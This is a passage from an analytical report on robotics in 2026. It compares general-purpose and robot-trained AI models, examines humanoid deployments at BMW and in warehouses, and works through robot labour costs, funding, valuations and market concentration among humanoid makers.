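| Ten RoboDojo tasks (simulated) | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Ten RoboLab tasks (simulated) | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Multi-fingered hands (simulated, score out of 100) | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

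These are Galbot's results, with π0.5 as the robot-trained model. In the RoboDojo test, Astra reviewed each sequence of movements that π0.5 proposed and either approved part of it or substituted its own correction. π0.5 supplied 86% of the movements. The combination did best where each model could do something the other couldn't. On the simpler RoboLab tasks, Astra needed little help, and π0.5's proposals may have interfered with its choices.

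Success also depends on how the two models share the work. When Wu and colleagues let Astra choose between acting itself and handing control to a VLA, it handed over too readily, and success on their development tasks fell from 90% to 58%. When the VLA proposed every movement and Astra refined it, success was 97%. The improvement from 54 to 58 successes out of 60 could be luck, but the harm from handing over too readily is clear.

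Even a good supervisor sometimes spoils an attempt that would have succeeded. *Body and Soul* (2026) separates the two effects. Astra supervised Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in 200 simulated kitchen scenes. It rescued 43.5% of the attempts that Xiaomi's model failed alone, and kept 90.4% of those that would have succeeded. If the robot-trained model succeeds alone with probability $p$, the combined success rate is

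$$0.904\,p + 0.435\,(1-p).$$

Xiaomi's model succeeded 57.5% of the time, so the formula gives a success rate of 70.5% for the combination, which matches the observed rate. Under the formula, supervision helps only when $p$ is below about 82%. If the same rates held in a factory, a model that succeeded 95% of the time would drop to 88% under Astra's supervision. In ten of the 37 rescues, Xiaomi's model had received the original instruction and made all the movements itself, so some of those ten may have been luck.

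*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. The combination of Astra and π0.5 beat each model alone on ten tasks but did worse than the better of the two on thirteen. It failed in 59 of the 237 episodes that Astra had solved alone.

Kim and colleagues ran the most useful physical test of a hybrid. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 40 demonstrations of each of four tasks, then had Astra use the camera images to give it instructions phrased like speech. The pair succeeded in 52 of 80 trials, compared with 41 for π0.5 alone. If the two were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time. The time saving was clearer, since successful trials took 40–60% less time than when Astra controlled the arm itself. Folding a cloth took 16 minutes instead of 31, which is still far too long for a laundry, and the success rate was 55% in both cases.

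Astra recorded half of the demonstrations in that experiment by controlling the arm without a person. A π0.5 model trained on 20 human and 20 Astra demonstrations per task did exactly as well as one trained on 40 human demonstrations. The researchers didn't test a model trained on only 20 human demonstrations, so Astra's may have added little. If Astra's demonstrations do prove as useful as human ones, a robot could record them at night using Astra, which is slow and expensive, then work during the day using a fast model trained on them.

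### Replacement or division of labour

Roboticists disagree about what this means for robot-trained models. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could handle both the reasoning and the movements. OpenAI acted on a similar view when it moved its robotics researchers into its main research group. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over, because it is slow, reacts badly to sudden changes and is too large to run on a robot.

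General-purpose models could most plausibly replace robot-trained ones for picking things up and putting them down with a simple gripper. Astra already beats robot-trained models that have no training for the task, and it is improving without needing a fleet of robots. For tasks that involve robotic fingers, tight fits or anything that moves unexpectedly, the evidence favours dividing the work between the two kinds of model. *VICTR* (2026) reached the same conclusion after a trial in which Astra controlled two physical arms. Astra was already a capable planner, but robot-specific models were better at the physical part.

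Dividing the work between the two kinds of model could still hurt companies that sell robot-trained models. If a general-purpose model interprets the scene, plans the job and detects mistakes, the robot-trained model only has to turn short instructions into quick, accurate movements. A smaller model might do that, and several suppliers could probably make one. The general knowledge that Physical Intelligence and Figure have been trying to build into their own models would then be worth much less.

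A fair test would run the newest models of both kinds on the same physical robots. RoboArena is a starting point, because its testers at different universities compare pairs of robot-trained models without knowing which is which. The organisers would have to add general-purpose models, give every entrant the same demonstrations, and impose the time limit a paying customer would. They should measure finished jobs per hour, cost per job and human interventions, and include tasks such as plugging in a cable or turning a screwdriver within the robot's hand.

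If a general-purpose model won at those tasks with only inverse kinematics to turn its commands into movements, there would be little reason to keep training robot models separately. If it won only when a robot-trained model made the movements, the next step would be to vary the size of that model. If a small, cheap one worked as well as π0.7, the general-purpose model's owner could claim most of the price.

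## How well robots do paid work

Customers pay for robots to finish work hour after hour, so they need to know more than the success rate. Four other measures cover most of what else they need.

- Cycle time is how long the robot takes to do the job once.
- Throughput is the number of jobs it finishes correctly per hour.
- Uptime is the share of its scheduled hours in which it can work, and isn't broken, charging or waiting for repair.
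- Interventions per hour are the times a person has to step in, either on site or remotely.

A robot with an 84-second cycle can attempt 43 jobs an hour. If it is available 90% of the time and succeeds in 99% of its attempts, it completes 38. Both the number and the length of human interventions matter. A robot that needs six two-minute interventions an hour takes up a fifth of one person's time. One person can look after at most five such robots, and fewer in practice, because two may need help at once.

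Long jobs need very reliable steps. If a job has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the robot finishes the whole job only 82% of the time:

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

A robot that completes each step of a 20-step job 99% of the time would finish the whole job about 82% of the time. At one attempt every five minutes, about 17 of the 96 jobs in an eight-hour shift would fail. To finish 99% of jobs, the robot would need 99.95% reliability at each step. It is often easier to improve how well the robot recovers from failures. If it detects and repairs half of its failed steps, each step effectively succeeds 99.5% of the time and the whole job 90%. These figures assume that steps fail independently. In practice, one awkward object may cause several failures in the same job, so the same number of failed steps would affect fewer jobs.

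### Figure's robots at BMW

The most detailed public record of a humanoid in a factory comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Two Figure 02 robots took part in an 11-month pilot there, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). They picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them.

Figure, which sells the robot, lists three targets for the job in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. The robot had to finish each cycle within 84 seconds, including 37 for loading. It had to place all three parts within 5 millimetres of the right position in more than 99% of cycles. The goal was zero human interventions per shift.

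Figure doesn't give the rates its robots achieved, but its totals allow an estimate. The robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in just over 1,250 hours of running time, or about 72 parts an hour. At three parts per cycle, they averaged one cycle every 150 seconds, which is 56% of the pace of the 84-second target. They may have met the target while loading, because the running time could include waiting for the line. All About Industries cites a higher figure from BMW of 1,000 sheets per robot per day, which is 100 an hour over a ten-hour shift, compared with the 129 an hour that an 84-second cycle would allow.

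The running time equals 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot. This fits Figure's mention of six months of daily running and suggests that the two robots seldom worked full shifts at the same time.

A robot could meet the placement target and still miss the target for interventions. A ten-hour shift has room for 428 cycles, so a robot that places parts correctly in 99% of them would fail about four times a shift, and only one shift in 74 would pass without a failure. The robot would have to correct nearly all of its own mistakes to avoid needing help. Figure writes that it learned from "every intervention logged", which implies that some interventions were needed. The forearm broke down more often than any other part, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot.

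BMW Group (2026) reports a ten-month deployment covering more than 30,000 cars and concludes that humanoids can safely do precise, repeatable work in real production. It gives no error or intervention rates either. BMW's decision to continue is stronger evidence than its praise. In June 2026 it announced a harder job for Figure 03, picking unsorted parts out of large containers and arranging them on a trolley in the order assembly workers need. This is BMW's first use of a humanoid in logistics anywhere, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*.

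Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls this work a "first demonstration", so it doesn't yet show sustained use. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports that Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, told reporters the robots were "still slower than humans" but advancing fast. BMW hasn't committed to legged robots or to Figure, and is also testing AEON, a robot with a human-like body on wheels, for assembling batteries at its Leipzig plant.

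Figure's robots look much faster in the company's own demonstrations. eWeek's *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* reports that they handled more than 22,000 packages in 17 hours during one livestream, or one every 2.8 seconds. The livestream is good evidence of endurance, but Figure chose the packages and the layout, and nobody was paying for the work.

### Digit in warehouses and factories

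Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, has been doing paid work for longer. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts plastic bins from mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor. The warehouse's operator, GXO, began with a pilot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

The main result comes from the robot's seller, Agility Robotics, which announced in *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes. MoveTheNeedle.news attributes the same total to GXO. If Digit started on the day of the contract and worked every weekday until the announcement, it moved about 270 totes a day. One robot could do that in an eight-hour shift by moving a tote every 106 seconds. If several robots shared the work, each was slower or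 spent much of the day idle. Agility doesn't say how many robots it used, how often they dropped a tote or how often people helped.

Digit has also worked eight-hour shifts since early 2025 at the parts maker Schaeffler's factory in Cheraw, South Carolina. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* counts only this site and GXO's as sustained operations, and treats the others as pilots, tests or early installations. Schaeffler owns a stake in Agility, so it has a reason to keep the robots beyond the work they do. Agility Robotics (2026) announced that Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm signed a paid agreement after a pilot, which may be a better sign of demand.

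Digit had worked more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites by June 2026, according to Quartz (2026). That equals about 32 years of work at one shift a day. The total is impressive for a humanoid, but it probably includes a good deal of testing, and hours don't measure output.

### Chinese car plants and a laundromat

There is less public evidence about humanoids in Chinese factories. Wang Xingxing has admitted that Unitree's robots aren't ready for large-scale use in car plants. He gave no figures, but the admission goes against his commercial interest as the seller, which makes it more believable than most sellers' claims.

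Weave's laundry robots, which run on Physical Intelligence's π0.6, came to need half as many interventions. For a business, the starting rate matters as much as the improvement. A fall from 20 interventions an hour to 10 would still let one person look after only a few robots, while a fall from two to one would let them look after many more. Weave is Physical Intelligence's customer, but it also sells the folded laundry, so the laundromat would be the fairest judge of the finished work.

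| Robot and job | Seller's figures | Customer's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal at BMW | 11 months, 1,250 hours, 90,000 parts | Ten months, 30,000 cars, 1,000 sheets per robot per day |
| Figure 03, sorting parts at BMW | None, described as a "first demonstration" | "Still slower than humans" |
| Digit, moving totes at GXO | More than 100,000 totes | The same total |
| Robots running π0.6, folding laundry for Weave | Missed grasps down 42% and interventions halved | Same results, given jointly with the seller |

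### NEO and its operators

1X's NEO depends on remote operators much more than Weave's laundry robots do. By late October, *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026) was describing NEO as shipping to American homes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) says that the model does the tasks it can and a person does the rest. It also cites *Wired*'s reporting that engineers had programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a video of NEO's new hands.

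1X doesn't appear to have published how much of NEO's work operators do, yet its business depends on that share. Suppose each robot costs 1X $20,000, the full purchase price, and lasts five years. The robot then costs $333 a month, which leaves $166 of a subscriber's $499 monthly fee, enough to pay for 11 hours of an operator's time at $15 an hour. If the household uses NEO for two hours a day, 1X loses money once operators do more than about 18% of the work. If the robot costs $10,000 to make, the limit rises to about 37%.

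An operator can watch several homes at once but can drive only one robot at a time. Demand will also be uneven, since many families want the kitchen cleaned after dinner, so 1X may have to pay operators to wait at quieter times.

### What an hour of robot work costs

A factory or warehouse can compare a robot with a worker by calculating what it pays for as much work as one person does in an hour:

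$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{price}/\text{life} + \text{software and maintenance} + \text{supervision}}{\text{scheduled hours} \times \text{uptime} \times \text{speed}}$$

The costs on the top line are for one year, and speed is a fraction of a person's speed.

Agility gave illustrative prices for its next robot, Digit v5, in a securities filing. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) lists about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, with a five-year life. The other inputs here are assumptions. The robot is scheduled for one shift, or 2,000 hours a year, with 90% uptime and 80% of a person's speed. One supervisor, costing $26 an hour, looks after ten robots, which adds $5,200 a year per robot.

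$$\text{cost} = \frac{\$44{,}000 + \$36{,}000 + \$5{,}200}{2{,}000 \times 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx \$59$$

Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, bases the wage on the US median for people who move materials by hand, about $18.38 an hour. Payroll taxes and benefits, or an agency's fee, bring the employer's cost to $24 to $28 an hour. The robot in this example therefore costs more than twice as much as a worker. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

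| Change | Cost of an hour's worth of human work |
|---|---|
| None | $59 |
| The robot works as fast as a person | $47 |
| Software and maintenance cost half as much | $47 |
| The robot and its installation cost half as much | $44 |
| The robot works two shifts a day | $31 |
| Each robot needs its own supervisor | $92 |
| The robot lasts two years | $105 |

A second shift saves the most, because it spreads almost all of the costs over twice as much work. Doubling the robot's speed would save slightly more, but a robot that already works at 80% of a person's speed has less room to improve. If the robot worked at 56% of target pace, the average for Figure's robots at BMW, the cost would be about $85. To match a $26 worker, the robot would need to work two shifts at a person's speed, which would bring the cost down to $25.

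The biggest risk is that a robot's working life will be short. Figure retired all its Figure 02 robots when it introduced Figure 03, at the end of the 11-month BMW pilot. Agility wrote off $2.8 million of equipment in 2025, from which Sankar infers that older robots were leaving service before their five years were up. A robot that still works can become obsolete if the maker stops supporting it or sells a much better one.

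Renting moves that risk to Agility. At the planned rate of $8,500 a month, Sankar calculates that Digit costs about $49 an hour on one shift and matches a worker's cost at roughly 330 hours a month, or two shifts. This comparison assumes Digit works as fast as the person it replaces. At 80% of that speed, it would have to work about 410 hours a month, or 95 hours a week. Many warehouses don't have that much work for it during the quieter parts of the year.

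Jonathan Hurst, Agility's co-founder, says the rent is meant to be comparable to the cost of human labour, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). If so, customers save money mainly by running the robot for longer than one person's shift. The first customers won't receive Digit v5 until the first half of 2027, so nobody can yet test these figures on a working robot. The calculation also leaves out changes to the building. Agility designed v5 to share space with people, whereas a robot that has to work in a separate area takes up floor space the customer is paying for.

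### Which strategies have robots at work

Among companies that build both the robot and its software, Agility has the strongest record of sustained paid use, but its robots do a small range of work. At GXO, Digit moves totes to a conveyor and stacks them on the floor. Agility controls Digit with a mix of conventional engineering and skills learned from demonstrations, so the robot's working hours are only partly evidence for learned models.

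Figure has tried two quite different jobs at BMW but has completed a long deployment only in the first, which Figure 02 did. The company mentions hand-eye coordination algorithms and calibration tools built for the site when describing that job, but not Helix. It credits Helix 02 with the second job, sorting by Figure 03. If the sorting job runs for a year at a competitive speed, it will be much better evidence for a general learned model than the first job was.

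Independent model makers have a stronger case that a learned model does the paid work, because π0.6 controls robots that fold laundry and others that pack orders. However, each customer fine-tuned the model for its own job and keeps people ready to correct it. The model has proved useful for several jobs, but each robot does only one. Skild's software is used more widely, but most installations predate the company's newest model.

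Large companies with their own sites have by far the most robots in daily use, and nearly all of these are specialised machines. At Hyundai's plant in Georgia, flat wheeled robots lift finished cars and carry them to the testing stations. In most car plants, people drive the cars to testing and occasionally hit a pillar, but Jerry Roach, a senior manager at the Georgia plant, says the robots have "never hit a pole". The humanoids in Tesla's factories also do specific tasks that engineers have programmed. The AI laboratories have the shortest record in paid work. Apptronik, DeepMind's closest partner, is still testing its robots at Mercedes-Benz.

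On this evidence, robots engineered for specific tasks still do most of the profitable work, while learned models have proved useful where objects vary too much to program every movement. Ben Armstrong of MIT thinks humanoids are unnecessary for many of the jobs they are taking on. He calls the humanoid "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" for tasks as basic as sorting parts. His criticism wouldn't apply to a humanoid that later did many other jobs in the same building, but no customer has yet reported using one that way.

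### What companies would have to disclose

Videos are a poor substitute for operating records. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked how robot makers labelled ten of their own videos in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous, and one was partly labelled. Five had no statement on whether the robot was autonomous, and the tenth could not be checked. None of the videos had a label showing when a person was steering.

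For each site, a fair comparison would need the following figures for the same period, preferably at least three months:

- the number of robots, their scheduled hours and their uptime;
- jobs attempted, jobs finished correctly, and damaged goods;
- every intervention, with the minutes of help on site and from remote operators;
- the speed and error rate of people, and of any cheaper machine that could do the same job;
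- the price the customer paid, and any shares it holds in the seller.

Companies should count all the hours in the period, including bad days and the weeks after a software update. They should also report how long engineers spent preparing the robot for the job, because a general model is supposed to shorten that time. If a robot took six months to learn its first task and a week to learn its second, the customer would have good reason to pay more for it than for a faster machine that can do only the first.

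Much of this data would cost little to collect. Figure already tracked cycle time, placement and interventions at BMW, and a company that employs remote operators needs to know their hours to pay them. Customers could ask for these records before renewing a contract, and publish them with the seller's agreement. GXO and Schaeffler are best placed to start, since both have used Digit for well over a year.

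## Revenue, entry and competition in the market

Good operating records would help customers bargain, but only if those customers can choose between rival suppliers. A market is contested when companies compete for the same paying customers, as when a warehouse asks two robot makers to quote for moving its bins and hires the cheaper one.

A contestable market is one that new companies could easily enter and leave, even if a single company supplies it today. *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982), by William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig, sets out the theory. For example, an airline may be alone on a route, but a rival can fly a plane there next month and move it elsewhere if the route doesn't pay. That threat keeps fares close to cost. The threat works only if newcomers can match the existing company's costs and recover most of their investment when they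 leave. Money they can't recover, such as the price of a mould for one robot's hand, is a sunk cost.

Robot companies are also in a race for investment. They can compete for funding and engineers for years without having any customers.

Models, robots and finished work are separate markets. A university that buys a Unitree humanoid can run Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on it, so the two companies don't compete for that university's money. A logistics company that wants its totes moved can choose among humanoids, conveyors and temporary workers.

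### Funding, valuation and revenue

Valuations in this industry have so far had little relation to sales. In the table, "filed" marks figures that a company had to disclose as a listed company, "announced" marks figures that it chose to publish, and "reported" marks figures that journalists or analysts obtained. Dollar equivalents assume 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Company | Latest funding | Valuation | Revenue |
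|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | At least $1 billion sought (reported, October 2026) | About $20 billion in those talks; $11.5 billion earlier in 2026 (both reported) | None yet (reported, October 2026) |
| Skild AI | $1.4 billion (announced, January 2026) | $14 billion (announced, January 2026) | About $30 million for 2025 (announced, August 2026); run rate of $100 million (announced, September 2026) |
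| Figure | Over $1 billion (announced, September 2025) | $39 billion (announced, September 2025) | Not known |
| Genesis AI | $500 million (announced, November 2026) | $3.5 billion (announced, November 2026) | Not known |
| Generalist AI | $400 million (reported, June 2026) | $2 billion (reported, June 2026) | Not known |
| AgiBot | Preparing to list in Hong Kong (announced, July 2026) | Target of 36 to 43 billion yuan, or $5 to $6 billion (reported, August 2026) | Almost 2 billion yuan, or $285 million, for January to June 2026 (announced, October 2026) |
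| Unitree | 5.9 billion yuan, or $845 million, from its share sale (filed, August 2026) | 281 billion yuan, or $40 billion (share price, 28 October 2026) | 1.8 billion yuan, or $260 million, for January to September 2026 (filed, October 2026) |

Physical Intelligence has the widest gap between valuation and revenue. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reports that two existing investors, Avenir and Lux Capital, are in talks to lead its new round. According to Sacra, the deal wasn't final on 27 October, and no completed round appears to have followed by early December. Investors valued the company at $2.4 billion in November 2024, so the new round would raise its valuation about eightfold before it has earned anything. Its backers include OpenAI, which now competes with it.

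Skild's figures come from the company, but Popa gives enough detail to check them roughly. Skild's software runs on "hundreds" of robots, presumably fewer than 1,000, so each would have to bring in more than $100,000 a year to reach an annual run rate of $100 million. Agility plans to charge about that much to rent out a whole Digit, so Skild's revenue probably includes more than licence fees for those robots. CNMRA, an industry site, says that Skild's 2025 revenue came mainly from licences and system integration projects. Skild also had little time to earn $30 million from deployed robots in 2025, because its first commercial deployment was around November.

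CNMRA's valuation of Figure dates from September 2025, before Helix 2.5. Some investors also have other reasons to back these companies. Dina lists the venture arms of Nvidia and AMD among Genesis AI's backers, and both chip makers gain if more companies train robot models. The smallest private valuation in the table is Generalist AI's, at $2B (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*).

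Unitree's share price shows how loosely a company's valuation can follow its business. TMTPost's *智元冲刺港股IPO，备战具身智能淘汰赛* put Unitree's value before it listed at about 42 billion yuan, close to the target that prospective investors gave for AgiBot. By 28 October, the stock market valued Unitree at about 281 billion yuan, roughly 120 times its revenue over the previous four quarters (杜, 2026, *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降*). That was about seven times AgiBot's target, a gap that the two companies' sales don't explain, since AgiBot had earned about 70% more than Unitree in the first half of the year.

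Unitree makes a profit, but it too depends on investors. Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) reports that Unitree's operations brought in 194 million yuan of cash in the first nine months of 2026. Its share sale brought in 30 times as much.

### Investors after GPT-6 Astra

According to 虎嗅网, funding for embodied AI companies fell back in September 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Investors now ask whether a general-purpose model could replace a company they might back. An industry insider told 虎嗅网 that valuations had been based on the belief that general-purpose models would struggle to control robots. Zhu Zheng, a co-founder of the Chinese startup GigaAI, said language-model companies might absorb embodied AI companies in only one or two years.

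Astra probably caused little of September's fall. Investors were already more cautious because regulators were examining humanoid listings more strictly and sales had lagged behind valuations. Funding rounds also take months to negotiate. Reports of the Genesis AI talks appeared in July, and the company announced the deal in November. Many rounds that closed in September must therefore have begun before Astra existed. A month's total can also swing widely when one company raises $1.4 billion, as Skild did in January.

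The talks at Physical Intelligence are better evidence of what investors think now, because they became public almost eight weeks after Astra's release. The company's valuation may nearly double, whereas it should have fallen if investors expected general-purpose models to replace robot-trained ones soon. Dina reports that opening the company's API increased investors' interest.

Investors in hardware seem to have welcomed Astra. 界面's *宇树上市后首份财报出炉，前三季度研发超去年全年* (2026) reports that by 28 October Unitree's shares had risen more than 70% from their low. Wang Xingxing's optimistic forecasts about GPT models that month may have helped, but they can't explain all of the gain because other robot shares were rising too.

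Researchers are just as divided. According to the investor Chen Zhe, about a third of the more than 100 people polled at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh agreed that robotics research was over, while the largest group regarded large models as a tool. Jia Peng, a co-founder of the startup 至简动力, said Astra had no productive value yet and expected it to need another three to five years to have any.

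### Competition to supply models

Robot makers can already choose between model suppliers, and some, such as Ultra, Apptronik and Hyundai, have worked with more than one. These companies could use one supplier's offer to negotiate with another. But suppliers with no revenue have made no sales, so Physical Intelligence and its rivals are mostly competing for trials. Dream Labs publishes an hourly price, while Sacra notes that Physical Intelligence didn't set a standard price per robot when it announced its API. This makes it hard for customers to compare the two companies' prices.

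How easily a newcomer can enter depends on what it wants to sell. A small team can fine-tune π0.5 or GR00T for a job such as folding towels, using rented computers. If nobody buys the result, the team stops renting and loses a few months' work. Because entering and leaving this part of the market is so easy, the threat of new competitors should keep prices for simple skills low.

Training a leading model from scratch, however, takes a budget like Figure's. Nearly the whole cost of training is sunk, because a model that performs worse than a free one is worth almost nothing, although a company that leaves the market could perhaps sell its recordings.

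General-purpose laboratories can avoid much of this cost. OpenAI built Astra mainly for other work, and could stop serving robot companies and still sell the model to programmers. Even if few robots run on Astra, the possibility of customers switching to it limits what other suppliers can charge for planning and simple grasping. Astra is too slow and imprecise to limit prices for work that needs fast finger movements.

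Robot makers are also entering the model market. Unitree plans to spend 2.02 billion yuan (about $290 million) from its share sale on developing models. One of Unitree's 2026 models, UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, has 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 2,500 hours of real robot data, according to Z Finance. Generalist AI has a much larger dataset of half a million hours, though the two companies collect different kinds of data. If Unitree's model becomes good enough, independent suppliers will lose a possible customer with tens of thousands of robots.

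This evidence suggests that new firms can enter the lower end of the market for models and that there are several serious rivals at the top, but competition for paying customers has barely begun. Skild is the only independent model maker in the table with substantial revenue, and some of that revenue probably comes from installation.

### Measuring concentration in humanoids

Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that humanoid makers shipped more than 22,000 robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 of them and Unitree more than 7,000.

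Economists often measure how far a few companies dominate a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

Here $s_1$ is the first company's share in per cent, and $n$ is the number of companies. A monopoly scores $100^2 = 10{,}000$, and ten equal companies score $10 \times 10^2 = 1{,}000$. The formula squares each share to give large companies more weight, because a company with 40% of a market has more power over prices than four companies with 10% each.

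| Maker | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 43% | 1,849 |
| Unitree | 31% | 961 |
| Galbot | 5% | 25 |
| UBTECH | 4.4% | 19 |
| Leju | 2.9% | 8 |
| All others | 13.7% | 0 to 38 |
| Total | 100% | about 2,860 to 2,900 |

The other makers add almost nothing to the concentration index if they are many and tiny, and at most 38 points if each is nearly as large as Leju. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A market with an index of 2,880 is as concentrated as one shared equally by about three and a half companies.

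Another count gives almost the same result. TechNode (2026) reports total shipments of about 19,100 for the same six months, with 8,400 from AgiBot and 5,900 from Unitree. These two companies' shares alone contribute 2,890 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

Counts for 2025 differ. CGTN (2026) reports that the consultancy Omdia credited AgiBot with 39% of the market, Unitree with 4,200 robots and UBTECH with 1,000. With total shipments of about 13,000, these figures put the concentration index between 2,600 and 2,800. CNMRA's minimum figures for Chinese makers alone total about 19,000, including more than 2,000 from Leju, and would put the index at only about 1,600. Concentration may therefore have risen a little or a great deal in 2026, depending on which count is right.

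The index also treats all humanoids as one product. An events company that wants a dancing robot wouldn't consider Digit, and few car plants could use a robot 1.2 metres tall. Counting units instead of revenue gives a $5,900 Unitree R1 the same weight as a $200,000 Digit. The market for factory work also includes conventional robot arms and human workers, and humanoids have only a tiny share of it.

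High concentration hasn't kept newcomers out. AgiBot started in 2023, and its founder, Deng Taihua, said that revenue was 300,000 yuan in the first year and more than 60 million in the second. 快科技's *人形机器人出货量全球第一！* (2026) reports that revenue passed 1 billion yuan in 2025. Newcomers can now also hire a contract manufacturer instead of building a factory. The London startup Humanoid, founded in 2024, uses Bosch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026), and CNMRA reports that Apptronik has a similar arrangement with the electronics manufacturer Jabil.

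Leaving the market is more expensive than entering it. A company that fails is left with unsold robots that a newer model has made less attractive, and with tools for making parts that nobody else uses. Investors have delayed such failures by continuing to fund losses. *Chinese robotics outfits AI2 Robotics and X Square Robots each secure funding* (Dotson, 2026) reports that both companies were valued at $2.8 billion in June. If going public becomes harder, companies that need a new funding round every year could run out of money. In most of the exits described so far, a larger company dropped a project it could afford to lose, such as Amazon's Blue Jay, or hired away another company's team, as at Covariant.

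### Prices and margins

Unitree's results are the best evidence that humanoid makers are competing on price. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 58.4% to 50.6% between the first and third quarters of 2026. If its costs per robot and product mix had stayed the same, an average price cut of 16% would have produced that fall. *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026) reports that some humanoids have become cheaper and that Unitree's prospectus repeatedly mentions growing competition.

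A shift towards cheaper robots could also lower the margin, even if no individual price changed. The low price of Unitree's R1 is not a price cut either, because the R1 is a much smaller robot than the H1.

Unitree is also spending more to win customers. Its selling costs tripled to 230 million yuan in the first nine months, partly because it hired more sales staff and promoted itself through appearances such as one at China's televised Spring Festival gala. Research spending grew almost as fast, and together these costs rose by more than gross profit. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 70% from a year earlier while net profit fell by 17%. Customers seem to be getting much of the benefit from competition between robot makers.

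AgiBot and Unitree lead the market for small humanoids but face competition from newer companies. Counterpoint calls AgiBot's X series and Unitree's G1 the workhorses of this market, and a research laboratory or events company can realistically choose between them.

### Who buys humanoids

Counterpoint estimates that more than 60% of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 still went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, where customers don't need them to do a useful day's work. About 19% went to service and guidance jobs, such as those in shops and pharmacies. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing for 5%, together about 4,000 robots, some of them in pilots.

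TechNode's figures look very different, with more than 70% of shipments going to industrial and commercial uses. The two estimates may simply classify uses differently. A humanoid rented out for a shopping-centre show counts as entertainment in one system and could count as commercial use in the other.

The type of buyer affects whether orders will last. A laboratory buys robots when it wins a grant, and an events company buys them while audiences still find them new. A factory that saves money with ten robots has a reason to order a hundred. Governments are also important buyers, directly or through projects they support. Z Finance cites a Reuters report from September that Chinese regulators had informally slowed some humanoid listings, partly over doubts that revenue from government-backed projects would continue. A leading brokerage told another Chinese outlet that it had received no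 such instruction.

Some customers are also shareholders. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a robot startup and then buys $10 million of its robots. The startup can report $10 million in sales, but it has received no more money than if the investor had put in $20 million at the start, and no independent customer has judged the robots worth buying.

Schaeffler is both a shareholder in Humanoid and a customer, with a binding agreement to deploy 1,000 to 2,000 of Humanoid's wheeled robots by 2032. AgiBot has ties to more companies. TMTPost counts five companies that AgiBot created, more than 20 investments and at least 17 joint ventures, and 杜's *机器人公司智元称启动赴港上市流程* (2026) lists the retailer JD.com and the carmaker SAIC among its shareholders. Any of these companies could use AgiBot's robots. That doesn't show that AgiBot's sales depend on them, but its listing documents should separate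 sales to related companies from other sales.

Foreign demand is a useful check because overseas buyers are less likely to depend on Chinese government projects. CNMRA estimates that about 30% of Chinese humanoids went abroad in 2025, with North America taking 30% of those exports and Europe 25%. The share exported was 39% for Unitree and 50% for AgiBot.

### Competition for finished work

Several large customers are trying more than one robot maker for factory or warehouse work.

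| Customer | Robot makers | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | Figure; the maker of AEON | Different jobs in different plants |
| GXO | Agility; Apptronik | A commercial contract with Agility; data collection and testing with Apptronik |
| Schaeffler | Agility; Humanoid | Owns shares in both |

These customers could compare the robots and drop the worse one, which gives the makers a reason to improve. None of the three pairings is yet a direct contest, because the robots do different jobs or are at different stages, and Schaeffler gains when either company's value rises. A tender for one job, with the losing bids made public, would be much stronger evidence of competition, as would a customer replacing one humanoid with another when its contract ended.

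Switching robot suppliers is harder than switching model suppliers. The new supplier has to connect its robot to the site's equipment, repeat the safety tests and train staff, so a customer that has spent $20,000 installing each robot won't switch to save $5,000.

General-purpose robots face their strongest competition from human workers and conventional automation. A warehouse can hire a person at short notice for a single busy month, or buy a conveyor that moves totes reliably. Robot makers have to beat those alternatives before it matters which robot is best. General-purpose robots still have a small share of the market for finished work, and they seldom compete with each other for the same job. Agility, which has one of the longest records of paid humanoid work, reported revenue of only $1.8 million before its stock-market listing.

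### Forecasts to 2050

Forecasts for humanoids assume that this will change. They vary widely even for 2026.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Growth |
|---|---|---|
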